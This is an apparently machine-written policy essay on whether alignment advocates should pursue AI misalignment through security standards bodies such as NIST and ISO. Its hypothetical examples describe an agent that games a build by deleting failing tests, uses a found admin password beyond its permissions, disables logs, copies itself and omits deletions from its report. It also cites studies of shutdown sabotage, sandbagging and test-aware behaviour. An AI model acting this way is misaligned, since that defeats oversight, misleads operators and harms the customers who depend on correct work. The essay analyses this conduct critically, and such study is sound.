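# Raising AI misalignment through security standards bodies: the case for, the case against and the record so far

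## Misalignment, security standards and the choice facing advocates

Misalignment means that an AI system pursues aims or takes actions that its developers and users did not intend, without anyone having attacked it. Alignment research is the study of how to prevent this. Security standards, which come from an older profession, are agreed documents on how organisations should protect their systems. Here the term also covers voluntary government guidance that organisations treat as standards.

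The fields of AI alignment and security began to overlap when AI systems started acting on computers and networks with little supervision. Government agencies, standards committees and volunteer groups now write security documents for such systems. Some alignment researchers and advocates respond to the consultations and join the working groups, hoping to keep misalignment on government agendas. Others in the alignment field doubt that the concern remains in the final documents, or think their colleagues' time would do more good elsewhere.

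### Misalignment, specification gaming and loss of control

The systems at issue are AI agents, which are built on an AI model and can use tools and take actions with lasting effects outside themselves. *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), a notice from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines an agent as having at least one generative AI model and "scaffolding" software that gives the model tools. With the right scaffolding, a model can run commands, edit files, send messages or pay an invoice.

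Suppose a software company gives an agent one instruction, to make the nightly build pass. The build is an automated run that assembles a program and tests it. Three tests are failing because the code that calculates customers' refunds has a fault. The agent deletes the tests, and the build passes.

This is specification gaming, which means meeting a goal or test as written in a way that defeats its purpose. The company wanted correct refunds, but the written goal was "the build passes." Nobody tampered with the agent. It runs the model the vendor shipped, and the instruction came from an employee who was authorized to give it.

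Misalignment is the wider term. In another version of the story, a colleague has locked the test files, and the agent finds an administrator's password in a configuration file and uses it to remove the lock. Again, nobody told the agent to do this, and the colleague had a reason for locking the files.

Loss of control means that the people involved can no longer reliably direct, correct or stop the system. If an engineer notices the missing tests, halts the run, changes the password and restores the files, the company has had a misaligned agent but has kept control of it. If the agent has also switched off the logs that would have shown her the problem, or has started copies of itself on other machines, halting the run may achieve nothing.

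Many engineers would see an AI system's deletion of tests as an ordinary product defect, to be fixed like any other. The deletion itself does little harm, but most alignment researchers care about such cases because of what the same tendency might do in far more capable systems with access to more than a build server. Much of the later disagreement about standards comes from this difference, since a document written about product defects may contain nothing that helps with the larger danger.

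### How information security defines harm

Information security traditionally defines harm by three properties. Confidentiality means that only the right people can read the information, integrity means that nobody has improperly altered the information or the system, and availability means that it works when its users need it. US law defines a security incident as an occurrence that actually or imminently jeopardises one of these properties "without lawful authority", or that violates or imminently threatens to violate the law, security policies or procedures, or acceptable-use policies. NIST has adopted the law's wording, and a footnote reproduces it in *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), by NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA, the civilian cybersecurity agency.

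That wording doesn't require an attacker. A flood in the server room destroys availability, and a clerk who emails the wrong spreadsheet breaches confidentiality. Most security work nevertheless starts from an adversary, which is sensible for ordinary software. A conventional program follows its code, so once its makers have tested it, the remaining risk comes largely from people who feed it hostile input, steal a password or abuse a job inside the firm. A threat model, the defenders' written account of what they are defending against, therefore typically lists possible attackers, their access and their goals. The usual controls follow from that list. Authentication verifies each user's identity, and "least privilege" restricts users to the access their jobs require.

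The company's agent fits this scheme well in only one version of the story. Using an administrator's password without permission is an incident, and a security team would recognise it at once, though it would probably look for an intruder. Deleting the tests is harder to classify, even though customers still get the wrong refunds. The company gave the agent permission to edit those files, so "without lawful authority" is difficult to establish, and the other half of the definition applies only if some policy forbids agents to delete tests. In general, the security vocabulary works well for misalignment that involves unauthorised access and poorly for misalignment that stays within the agent's permissions.

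US officials have noticed the gap. NIST's January 2026 consultation listed the behaviour of uncompromised models as a risk alongside attacks and planted backdoors. The October 2026 guidance from NIST, NSA and CISA distinguishes a "control incident", in which the AI system is the source, from a cybersecurity incident, in which a system or information is the target.

### Who writes the documents

In the United States, most government guidance in this area comes from NIST, an agency of the Department of Commerce that cannot issue fines. According to a legal summary on Mondaq, NIST's task is to develop voluntary AI standards, guidelines and risk-management frameworks with stakeholders. Its publications include a catalogue of security and privacy controls for information systems, the AI Risk Management Framework, and a taxonomy of attacks on machine learning. CAISI, a small centre within NIST,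 evaluates advanced AI models and writes about the security of AI agents.

ISO and IEC write formal international standards in committees and publish jointly on information technology. Their members are national standards organisations, such as ANSI for the United States and BSI for Britain. A draft international standard passes if two thirds of the participating members that vote are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes are against, which favours wording that few delegations object to. ETSI, a European body that grew out of telecommunications, lets companies and public authorities join directly. CEN and CENELEC bring together Europe's national standards organisations, and the European Commission has asked them for standards to accompany the EU's AI Act. Those standards carry unusual weight because, once the Commission has published a standard's reference in the EU's Official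 Journal, a firm that follows it is legally presumed to meet the requirements it covers.

Threat taxonomies are named and ordered lists of the ways a system can be attacked or fail. OWASP, a non-profit foundation, publishes "Top 10" lists that volunteers write. MITRE, a US non-profit that runs research centres for the federal government, keeps ATLAS, a catalogue of techniques for attacking AI systems, and Microsoft has published its own taxonomy of failures in agents. Countries don't vote on any of these, and their writers can revise them in months. Testers and toolmakers adopt the names and categories, so they are more likely to test for a failure that has an entry.

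Texts also move between these bodies. The British government wrote a code of practice on the cyber security of AI and took it to ETSI, which turned it into a technical specification. NIST's AI consortium is made up of outside organisations that advise on measurement and standards. One of its task groups writes "zero drafts" of standards to pass on to the private-sector-led standards process, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Renames AI Consortium, Invites New Members* (2026).

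### From scope to purchase order

Take a NIST guideline on agents as the text to follow, since NIST does more of its drafting in public than most.

The first decision is whether to produce a document, and it may be made well outside NIST. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* reports that the October 2026 guidance goes back to a recommendation in the White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025. An advocate who wants a topic considered at this stage needs to get the attention of the people who write such plans.

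Scoping comes next, often through a request for information (RFI), in which the agency publishes questions before it has a draft. For the January 2026 RFI, anybody could comment through the government's regulations website between 8 January and 9 March, and NIST said it would post every relevant comment unredacted. An outsider's comment thus becomes a permanent public record that later drafters and journalists can cite. NIST marked nine of the 24 lettered questions as priorities for people short of time. The question about lessons from fields other than AI and cybersecurity was not among them, although respondents could raise relevant matters that no question covered.

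NIST requested information on the security of agents whose actions make persistent changes outside themselves, and it excluded general material on generative AI unless the commenter tied it directly to the security of agents. NIST would therefore have welcomed a comment about the agent with the administrator's password, but not one about misaligned aims as such.

Staff then write the draft, and access during this phase depends on membership and invitation. The NIST consortium brought together more than 280 organisations, including non-profits, state and local governments, Microsoft, Google and OpenAI. Other organisations can send a letter of interest, and NIST expected to review applications about twice a year from June 2026, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Renames AI Consortium, Seeks New Members* (2026). Members have to contribute expertise, products, data or models. A small alignment organisation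 could contribute expertise, though this would take staff time.

The consortium's work is hard to follow from outside. According to FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members*, NIST had not shared records of the consortium's meetings, goals or accomplishments. When NIST reorganised the consortium in May 2026, none of the six task groups it announced was about agents. By October there was a Task Group 8 on agent capabilities, monitoring and containment, and its members gave feedback on that month's guidance, which also drew on a NIST workshop in May. A seat in the group probably gave more influence over that document than a well-argued letter, though outsiders cannot check this.

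A public draft usually brings a second round of comments. On 24 November 2026, CAISI, by then renamed, asked for comments on the draft of NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), where uplift means the extra ability that an AI system gives its user. Comments at this stage can change a definition, add an example or remove a sentence. They seldom change what the document is about, because the drafters can reject a new topic as out of scope. US regulators must respond to significant comments on binding rules, but not to comments on voluntary guidance, and NIST promised only to consider the comments it received in January.

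Once the final version is published, its influence depends on the people who buy and sell software. A procurement officer copies its headings into a questionnaire for vendors, and an auditor or insurer asks for evidence on each point. NIST, NSA and CISA made this easier in October by tagging most of their practices with the codes of NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, so that security teams can add them to their existing checklists. Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) points out that a separate set of voluntary AI commitments can over time shape what counts as reasonable conduct, even for companies that never signed. Voluntary guidance could have the same legal effect.

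Advocates can therefore work through buyers without going through a standards committee. A bank or hospital group can require in its contracts that vendors test agents for uninstructed actions, even if no standard mentions them. Definitions can spread this way too. According to the Mondaq summary, agencies have used the statutory definition of AI in contract requirements, reporting obligations and grant programmes. If an advocate gets a phrase into a definition early, it can reach many documents, but so can a phrase that someone else has narrowed.

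### The changes of name

The UK's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute in February 2025, and the US AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. CAISI had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) by 12 October 2026, when CNA published *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. That change followed Executive Order 14434 of 29 September 2026, under which US federal agencies write "super intelligence" (SI) instead of "artificial intelligence" (AI).

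President Trump had told the UN General Assembly a week earlier that the word "artificial" makes the technology "sound fake", as MeriTalk reported. According to the full text printed in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*, the order applies to correspondence, websites, reports, policy documents and other non-statutory papers of the executive branch. Agencies need not change regulations, contracts or grants already issued. Arnold & Porter stress that the order changes no statute and imposes no obligations on private parties. The order gave the president's science adviser 60 days, until late November, to propose legislation with a new federal definition, which only Congress can enact.

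The new federal term "super intelligence" is likely to mislead readers who know the word from alignment research, where it means a system that far exceeds human ability in nearly every field. Until Congress acts, the federal term has the same scope as the old statutory definition of AI, which covers machine-based systems, including spam filters, that make predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that humans set. International standards and state laws still use the term AI, and according to Mondaq's summary, problems could arise if federal terms diverge from them.

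The loss of the word "safety" from official names in 2025 may matter more. Governments had worked on misalignment under that heading, and FedScoop describes the US renaming as a pivot away from safety. Officials at bodies with "security" or "standards" in their names find it easier to justify work on a security problem, which is largely why advocates began to describe misalignment as one.

### The strategic question

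Alignment researchers and advocates are few, so they have to decide how much of their time to put into security standards, consultations and threat taxonomies. Supporters argue that security documents already reach the people who build and buy agents, so adding misalignment to them would bring controls, tests and someone responsible for it. Critics expect drafters to reword the concern until it fits their scope, so that companies meet the listed requirements while the danger remains. Others would rather spend the time on technical research, binding law or direct work with AI developers, because they expect it to achieve more there even if the standards turn out well.

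## The case for working through security standards

The argument for standards work predates AI agents. *Standards for AI Governance* (Cihon, 2019) argued that existing institutions could spread AI safety rules across borders, and that AI researchers should help write those rules. Peter Cihon was then a research affiliate at the Center for the Governance of AI in Oxford, and the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative funded the work. Later supporters have added steps to the argument and use the language of security instead of safety, but much of their reasoning is already in his report.

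### Existing institutions, missing researchers

Standards bodies such as ISO cannot punish anyone, but Cihon's central point is that other institutions enforce their standards. Members of the World Trade Organization must use international standards in their product regulations where suitable ones exist, but may depart from them for safety or national security reasons. Governments write standards into law or make them a condition of purchase. Multinational firms demand them of suppliers, and a firm that must comply in one large market may comply everywhere to simplify administration. Firms that adopt standards can also get lower insurance premiums and some protection in lawsuits.

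By 2017 firms in 159 countries held almost 40,000 certificates for ISO's standard on managing information security. Its standard on environmental management had spread further, to 171 countries and more than 360,000 certificates, even though certification could cost a firm more than $100,000 per facility. But Cihon writes that the environmental standard had clearly not solved the larger environmental problems.

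Cihon sorts standards partly by who gains from them. Everyone who adopts a Wi-Fi protocol benefits when others adopt it, so it spreads without policing. A firm that obeys a pollution rule pays for its neighbours' benefit, so somebody has to check compliance and reward it. Most rules against misalignment would resemble the pollution rule. The software company whose agent deleted its failing tests would bear the cost of checking for such behaviour, while much of the benefit would go to its customers. Market pressure also weakens the further a practice is from an ordinary sale, and Cihon thought a standard for safety in basic AI research unlikely "without concerted effort from the AI community". This is his main reason for asking researchers to take part, since companies will write compatibility standards without encouragement.

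Cihon also thought a technical expert would achieve more on a committee than before a parliament. Legislators may hear her testimony and then write the law without her. Committee members draft the text themselves, have to give technical reasons for their changes, and can continue their research. Consensus in these bodies doesn't require unanimity, and members often reach it through small changes of wording. Cihon counted this as an advantage, but critics of the security route worry about those small changes.

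In 2019, Google and Microsoft were the only leading AI organisations on the US committee that feeds into the AI work of ISO and IEC, and no leading AI organisation sat on the British one. Influencing a committee takes expertise, money, current information about its business and knowledge of how the institution works. In Cihon's view, AI researchers had the expertise and money but lacked the information and institutional knowledge.

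Researchers could also write a standard elsewhere and transfer it to ISO later, as happened with Bell Laboratories' programming language C and Adobe's PDF format. Cihon sketched a modest safety standard under which a research team would record, before starting a project, a precise specification of the system, the measures it had taken to make the system robust, and its methods of assurance. Later versions could add outside certification and, for high-risk projects, monitoring.

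Other organisations were already trying this approach. When NIST asked in 2019 for advice on a federal plan for AI standards, the Center for the Governance of AI responded jointly with several groups, including the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from AI. CHAI, an alignment research centre at the University of California, Berkeley, pointed NIST to Cihon's report in its own comments.

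### From best practice to law

A later Effective Altruism Forum post by O'Keefe, Leung and Anderljung, *How technical safety standards could promote TAI safety*, explains how a good practice becomes a legal duty. TAI, or transformative AI, usually means AI that would change society about as much as the industrial revolution did. Cihon had thanked all three for comments on his report, so their post extends his argument rather than independently supporting it.

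By one account, standards in the United States often begin with safety experts in industry, who talk informally and converge on what works. Private standards organisations turn some of these practices into standards, under rules that guarantee open participation, a balance of interests and a right of appeal. If the government then passes a regulation that the standards fit, the regulation can refer to them. International bodies such as ISO try to harmonise the results across countries. The EU often legislates first and develops standards afterwards, as it has with the AI Act.

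O'Keefe and his co-authors claim that privately written standards are one of the main sources of compulsory safety measures and will probably remain so, though they do not necessarily think this is the best way to regulate a technology. If alignment researchers have no standards ready, lawmakers will adopt somebody else's.

Proponents also see uses for standards that never become law. Outsiders can judge a developer against an established standard. US antitrust law gives special protection to genuine standards work, so competing AI companies can cooperate on safety through that work with less legal risk. A firm that follows a written standard also doesn't have to work out the practice for itself.

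The post acknowledges that industry employees fill many of the seats in standards bodies, that the process is slow, and that a copy of a standard often costs hundreds of dollars. The three suspected that existing organisations would not handle transformative AI adequately, and proposed investigating a new one devoted to it, which would take several years to build. To guard against checklist compliance, they wanted rules forbidding companies to infer that a system is safe merely because it meets a list of requirements. They also wrote that safety researchers' time is very valuable and that researchers "should not reallocate it lightly".

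A comment beneath the post, evidently by Cihon since its writer refers to "my initial report", raises an objection from a supporter of the standards approach. He says standards have difficulty influencing "the vanguard" because they usually spread practices from the leading developers to everyone else. Frontier companies are the most likely to meet new forms of misalignment first, so an alignment standard would have to influence the leading developers rather than spread their practices. Cihon calls this an obvious challenge, though not an insurmountable one.

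### The argument in its security form

Cihon and the authors of the Forum post were writing about standards for AI safety. Cihon cited cybersecurity largely as proof that standards can spread. To get from their argument to agent security standards, a supporter has to add that misalignment fits under the heading of security. Put in order, the present argument runs:

1. Security standards for AI agents will influence what governments require and what buyers expect, whether or not alignment researchers help to write them.
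2. Drafters can describe misalignment as a security problem and still keep what makes it dangerous.
3. A few well-informed participants can get that description into a final text.
4. Organisations that adopt the text then build, test or supervise their agents differently.
5. The people who do this work could not do more good with the same time elsewhere.

The conclusion is that some alignment researchers should take part in writing security standards. Nobody in this camp proposes that most of them should.

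### Cihon at NIST

NIST's January 2026 notice opening the consultation on agent security listed Peter Cihon, a senior advisor at CAISI who wrote the 2019 report, as the contact for questions. According to TechCongress' *Peter Cihon*, a short biography, he leads industry partnerships and standards development at CAISI and earlier worked as a researcher with the Centre for the Governance of AI.

Cihon remained interested in the subject after 2019. An undated AI-FAR research profile, *Peter Cihon*, describes his project on legal means of keeping meaningful human control over AI systems. After the consultation, he and four others wrote NIST's account of the responses, *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026).

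A commenter who wrote to NIST about loss of control therefore had at least one reader who knew the literature. The case also suggests that the strategy can work through careers as well as comments, since a person who once urged researchers to join the standards process now helps run part of it. It is weak evidence that outside arguments persuaded NIST. NIST did not name the drafters of the passage on misaligned models, and a senior advisor is constrained by statute and by his superiors' priorities. If the passage was included because of one sympathetic official, it may be removed after he leaves.

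### Staying power

Supporters expect a concern that is part of security work to survive changes in government priorities better than one that depends on the word "safety". The renaming of government AI safety institutes in 2025 is a partial test of this.

In Britain the work continued openly after the institute changed its name in February 2025. Its researchers then published RepliBench, a set of tests for the abilities an AI agent would need to copy itself and keep running without permission. That July the institute launched the Alignment Project, a fund of about £15 million for outside research on alignment and on controlling AI systems that may be misaligned. The British case is evidence that an institute with "security" in its name can support alignment research, but it is weak evidence about standards, because the fund pays for research and not for drafting them.

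American officials went further in removing the old vocabulary. *Wired* reported in March 2025 that NIST had sent members of its AI consortium a revised cooperation agreement that dropped "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the skills expected of them and added a request to prioritize reducing "ideological bias".

Ten months after NIST removed "AI safety" from its consortium agreement, its notice on agent security referred to uncompromised models that "exhibit specification gaming or otherwise pursue misaligned objectives". Supporters of working through security standards would expect the vocabulary of alignment research to return to federal documents in this way.

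But NIST included such models only where their behaviour threatens confidentiality, availability or integrity. In the same notice, NIST also mentioned "catastrophic harms to public safety" in connection with security vulnerabilities, giving the development and use of chemical, biological or nuclear weapons as an example. The catastrophic-risk framing did not return with the word "misaligned". It is also uncertain whether the security framing preserved the concern. Interested staff may have been enough, and the statute NIST cited as its authority for the notice still covers the safety of AI systems.

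### Firms that would not read an alignment paper

A standard can lead a hospital group to guard against misalignment even if its security chief has no opinion about it. Cihon noted that an environmental standard had spread sustainable practices to middling firms that did not compete on being green. Supporters expect security standards to spread practices in the same way, since even formally voluntary standards can become expected practice through contracts, audits and the courts.

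Companies also seem to want such documents. Riggs and colleagues found wide agreement among commenters that security worries were holding back agent adoption. Commenters asked the government to provide implementation guidance, help with information sharing, and promote standards.

*NIST RFI Response* (Mallah, 2026), the Future of Life Institute's answer to the same consultation, sets out how this could work for agents. Mallah thinks legal liability would influence firms most, once it was clear that existing law already makes developers and deployers answerable for the harm their agents do. Minimum security requirements in federal purchasing would have the next largest influence. A security department could install the controls he proposes without first settling any question about a model's aims. The organisation grants an agent each permission explicitly and for a limited time, and the agent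 cannot pass permissions on. A person has to authorise irreversible actions. Tamper-evident logs record the agent's plans and tool calls, so that an investigator can see how it arrived at a result.

These controls would have helped the software company more with the agent's use of an administrator's password than with its deletion of the failing tests. With narrow, expiring credentials, there might have been no such password for the agent to use. The agent could still have deleted the tests, because it had permission to edit those files. Anyone who checked the log could then have seen what happened.

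Adoption of this kind mostly reaches organisations that deploy models trained by others. These organisations can limit a misaligned agent's actions but cannot change its goals. This fits Cihon's remark about the vanguard, and it means the benefit depends on how much of the danger lies in ordinary deployments rather than inside the companies that train the models.

### Questions that drafters have to ask

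Supporters also expect standards work to create demand for alignment research. A good standard has to define a failure, explain how to test for it, and help organisations decide which failures to fix first. None of this is finished for misalignment. Security teams commonly score software vulnerabilities from 0 to 10 and fix the worst first, but an agent that deletes its own tests has no obvious place on such a scale. Even the general vocabulary is loose. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) notes that people who call for standards on advanced AI often leave unclear what they mean by "standards".

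Research would help most with measurement. In *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) recommend that standards for monitoring AI systems specify how quickly a monitor must detect a problem, how often it may raise a false alarm, and how much of the system's activity it must cover. Drafters who follow this advice will soon ask for alignment research, because nobody can set a false-alarm rate for misaligned behaviour without a collection of examples that experts agree are misaligned and experiments that test monitors on them.

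In January 2026, NIST asked how mature the available methods were and where research should concentrate. Mallah replied that nobody has a validated method for predicting or detecting unplanned coordination among many agents, and that researchers cannot yet reliably tell whether a system behaves differently when it recognises a test. Without that ability, he argued, no regime that relies on evaluations is sound. His first priority for NIST's own work was protocols for reliable shutdown and containment.

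This gain is still a prediction. An agency can collect research questions without funding any of them, and drafters who lack a measurement can take the easier option of writing "appropriate monitoring" and leaving the rest to the auditor.

### How security experts ranked standards

Supporters can cite the agenda by Gekker and colleagues, published in July 2026, which ranks establishing AI security standards seventh in its printed list of the ten most cost-effective priorities in AI security.

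Researchers from Irregular, an AI security company, and the research organisation RAND began with five interviews and drew up about 60 possible projects. Fourteen people then attended a workshop, seven from industry, four from government and three from civil society. They proposed further projects and scored each one's importance from 1 to 5. The researchers converted those scores to −10, 0, 1, 10 and 100, so that a single top mark counts as much as ten marks of 4. Seven other experts estimated the effort each project would take, and the researchers searched public sources for work already under way. They combined the results as follows:

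cost-effectiveness = average importance ÷ (average effort × (existing efforts + 1))

The added 1 stands for the new project that somebody would start. The formula favours easy work that few others are doing.

Security standards scored 32.5 for importance, too low for the top ten on that measure, and 0.54 for cost-effectiveness. They rank eighth on cost-effectiveness if the count includes protocols for auditing AI companies, which scored higher but appear only in the list by importance. A public hub of security documents and training materials ranked first on cost-effectiveness, with a score of 2.29, but scored only 8.75 for importance. Frameworks for controlling what agents may do in the outside world, which bear more directly on misalignment, scored 46 for importance and 0.03 for cost-effectiveness. These scores imply that importance was divided by about 60 for standards and roughly 1,500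 for the agent frameworks, to account for effort and existing work. Standards therefore rank high in large part because they were judged to be relatively easy to write or because the field was judged to be relatively empty.

The workshop participants were also scoring a security project, not misalignment work. The project was to formulate "technical standards for securing the critical components of AI models", such as a model's weights, the learned numbers that an attacker would want to steal. The agenda's discussion of the project does recommend that standards for agents address task alignment. Two neighbouring entries in the ranking look relevant. The fifth is a study of how an AI system might attack the computers that host it, but the version the experts scored concerned a system acting "at the direction of an attacker". The ninth is a clearer taxonomy of how AI security relates to control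 and alignment.

Gekker, who led the work, is employed by Irregular, which two of his co-authors founded. They disclose that the company sells testing and auditing services and could profit from more security standards. RAND had independent reviewers look for signs of bias. A larger problem here is that all 68 projects in the final pool were AI security projects. The ranking can support the view that standards are a good choice for somebody who has already decided to work on AI security, but it doesn't compare them with alignment research, legislation or work inside AI companies.

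### Misalignment as an insider threat

Mallah's filing of 7 March 2026 shows how an advocate can explain misalignment in terms security officials know. He lists the "synthetic insider threat" among five kinds of threat that set agents apart from ordinary software. In security work, an insider threat is an employee or contractor who misuses access the organisation granted. Security departments already know that a valid password proves little about its holder's intentions, and many have staff and software for monitoring trusted people.

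In Mallah's version, the insider is an AI agent that pursues misaligned objectives using legitimate access. Defences at the network's edge do not stop it because it is authorised to be inside, and it has no social life in which colleagues could notice odd behaviour. It can gather data, credentials and influence in small steps, each of which the rules permit. An agent that understands an organisation well enough to do complex work there may also understand how the organisation monitors it, and Mallah insists that these are the same ability. He therefore wants organisations to treat the gradual build-up of credentials, stored information and knowledge of the organisation as a warning sign, even if no single action has set off an alarm.

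In ordinary red-teaming, testers play the attacker and look for unauthorised actions, so they would miss an agent that commits none. Mallah therefore asks for long observation under realistic conditions instead. Evaluators would watch whether the agent collects more data or credentials than its tasks need, shapes the information its overseers see, tries to leave something behind that would survive a shutdown, or deliberately underperforms when it suspects a test. For the most advanced systems, they would also compare the agent's behaviour with and without monitoring.

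Describing misalignment in security terms preserves a surprising amount of the concern. A security officer who reads the passage learns that an uncompromised system can pursue the wrong aims, that it may behave well only when observed, and that each step it takes may be authorised. Mallah also covered loss of control, arguing that an organisation can keep the formal authority to shut down its agents while losing the skill to manage without them. All of these points were made in response to NIST's questions about security.

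The insider comparison best fits a capable agent that plans over weeks and hides its purpose. The agent that deleted tests to make the build pass had no long plan and hid nothing, and a programme designed to catch insiders could easily overlook it. The comparison also directs attention to detection and containment. An employer cannot retrain a disloyal employee's motives, but a developer can at least try to change how a model learns its aims, and a security department will seldom think to ask for that.

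As evidence of the threat, Mallah cites tests in which AI models sabotaged shutdown mechanisms, copied themselves to avoid termination, and underperformed on purpose. Because researchers staged those tests, they show that models can act this way under some conditions, but not how often agents inside companies do. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, also answered NIST's request, so officials could compare a developer's view with an advocacy group's.

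### What the evidence has to support

The best-supported part of the case is the expectation that governments and buyers will rely on security standards for agents, because they have relied on standards in many other industries. The rest of the case depends on what happens to particular documents and the organisations that use them.

A fair test of translating misalignment into security terms is to compare what advocates proposed with what the drafters published. The case holds up if the final texts still cover an agent that nobody attacked and that stayed within its permissions, and if they give testers something to do about it. If they cover only unauthorised access, the security route has kept just the part of misalignment that security teams would have dealt with anyway. The advocates' influence is harder to establish. Officials may have included the subject on their own initiative, as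 Cihon's presence at CAISI illustrates, in which case the advocates' comments made less difference than it appears from the published text.

Certificates and adoption figures are not enough to show that security standards change conduct. Supporters also need signs that organisations following the standards have fewer or smaller failures than comparable organisations that don't, and that the same is true of the companies training the most capable models. Even this would not settle whether the time spent on standards work would do more good elsewhere.

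## The case that the security route weakens the concern

Sceptics can grant that governments and buyers will rely on security standards for agents. They doubt what the finished standards will contain and how companies and officials will use them. They make three independent arguments. The dilution argument is that drafters may reword misalignment until it fits a document's scope. The checklist compliance argument is that firms may adopt the text and then claim to have dealt with the problem. The argument about catastrophic-risk framing is that officials may come to regard misalignment as a routine defect because the people raising the concern present it that way.

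### What a security definition leaves out

In *AI Safety vs. AI Security*, Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025) put accidents under safety and deliberate attacks under security. They illustrate the difference with a message that Alice sends to Bob over a network. To detect errors caused by noise on the line, she can attach a checksum, a short number computed from the message, which Bob recomputes. But Eve can alter the message on purpose and attach a new checksum, so detecting her changes requires a code that only someone with a shared secret key can compute. The researchers also put misaligned objectives under safety, including the possibility that advanced systems pursue them with irreversible results.

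A misaligned agent is like Alice holding the key but writing the wrong message. Bob's check passes because the message really does come from her.

A standard built on this definition would miss misalignment altogether. NIST's January 2026 notice did cover uncompromised models, but only those that threaten one of the three security properties. The dilution argument is therefore strongest for misaligned behaviour that threatens none of them.

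Suppose the software company's agent reports that the build passes but leaves out the three tests it deleted. The report is true, and the agent has altered no record. This is arguably a loss of integrity, but few security teams would open a case. Or suppose that after a year of good results the engineers stop reading the agent's changes, and the last person who understood the refund code leaves. The company has lost its oversight of the agent, but US law defines an incident as an "occurrence", and there is no particular event to report. An agent that buys cloud services might, over several hundred purchases, favour suppliers that give it more computing time. Each purchase is within its budget and permissions, and only somebody who studied them all together would suspect that the agent had an aim.

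The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, published *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* (2025) after the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The government had listed the harms the institute would study: biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. The Center noted that each of these had a clear perpetrator. It wrote that AI systems had already shown strategic deception and resistance to shutdown, and could malfunction in water systems, power grids or on the battlefield. It compared focusing only on misuse to worrying about the pilot and ignoring the safety of the aircraft. Still, the Center told American policymakers that they could copy the new name as long as their institute kept working on both misuse and the risks inherent in the systems.

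The best reply to the dilution argument is that drafters can widen the definition. The *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (2025), from a company that sells security products, keeps the three traditional security properties and adds accountability. It treats security and safety as complementary within one risk framework and places alignment to human values under safety. Lin and colleagues also stress that the two fields depend on each other. For example, a model that is too trusting because of misaligned objectives is easier for an attacker to manipulate with planted instructions.

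Drafters could therefore put a safety section beside the security section, or treat misalignment as a weakness that attackers exploit. A separate safety section keeps the whole concern, but buyers who only want security can skip it. Treating misalignment as an exploitable weakness puts it in the part those buyers read, but describes the agent as a victim of attackers. So security documents can cover misalignment, but they may cover less of it with each draft. Sceptics can point out that NIST dropped misalignment wording from a profile in 2024.

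### A secure agent that still does harm

In The Box Commons' *Comment on NIST CAISI RFI 2025-0035* (2026), acting executive director Brice Love called NIST's framing of agent security "dangerously incomplete" because an agent that nobody has compromised can still cause catastrophic harm. He asked NIST to recognise "behavioral misalignment" as a class of threat separate from attacks. He also wanted testers to check whether a system does harm while operating exactly as designed, since encryption, access controls and signed code do nothing to prevent that.

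The argument's merit does not depend on who made it, but the filing is weak evidence of what anyone else thinks. The Box Commons described itself as a trade association "in formation" that builds credentials for the behavioural safety of agents. It asked NIST to write assessment criteria suited to such credentials and to run a pilot, and it offered to help. The filing's presence in the public record does not mean that NIST endorses it.

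Love's main examples also do not involve loss of control, in the sense of people losing the ability to stop a system. They are two lawsuits over the deaths of people who had used chatbots. The family in one of them had filed suit two days before Love wrote, so the facts were still allegations. Both suits rely partly on features that allegedly kept users attached to the product, which would not be misalignment if a company built them in on purpose. Love uses "catastrophic" for the death of an individual, whereas alignment researchers usually mean harm on a very large scale. He also wanted NIST to use the security route and to define security more broadly.

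### Safetywashing and the listed control

A company can also adopt good wording and change nothing. Alignment researchers call a similar problem "safetywashing", after "greenwashing". Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, used the term for presenting general improvements in AI as progress on safety. Many of them worked at the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit. They studied whether a high score on a safety benchmark, a standard test for AI models, showed anything more than general capability.

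The researchers collected 26 chat models' scores on 12 tests of general ability, such as mathematics and common-sense reasoning. They used a statistical method called principal component analysis to find the single scale along which the models differed most. This scale accounted for about 71% of the variation, and they used each model's position on it as its capability score. They then calculated how closely each safety benchmark's ranking of the models matched the ranking by capability. A figure of 100% means the same order, and a negative figure means that more capable models tended to do worse on the safety benchmark. They treated anything below 40% as low.

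| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long passages; used in research on supervising stronger models | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 78.7% |
| CrowS-Pairs | Stereotypes | 28.5% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Power-seeking and harmful conduct in text adventure games | −49.9% |
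| Sycophancy | Repeating the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |

A developer can raise its scores on the first four by training a larger model, which it would probably do anyway. Warnings from a test's designers didn't prevent misuse. One bias benchmark included a set of unambiguous questions only for comparison, but Google DeepMind reported its results on them as a safety measure.

The study covered models from 2024 and earlier and did not examine standards, but its method could be used to test whether a standard's misalignment items have any effect. A large bank with a well-funded security department will meet most lists of controls on passwords, logging and staff training, whether or not anybody there has thought about misalignment. If firms' results on the misalignment items merely follow their general security spending, those items have changed nothing, but the bank can now claim to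 have handled the problem.

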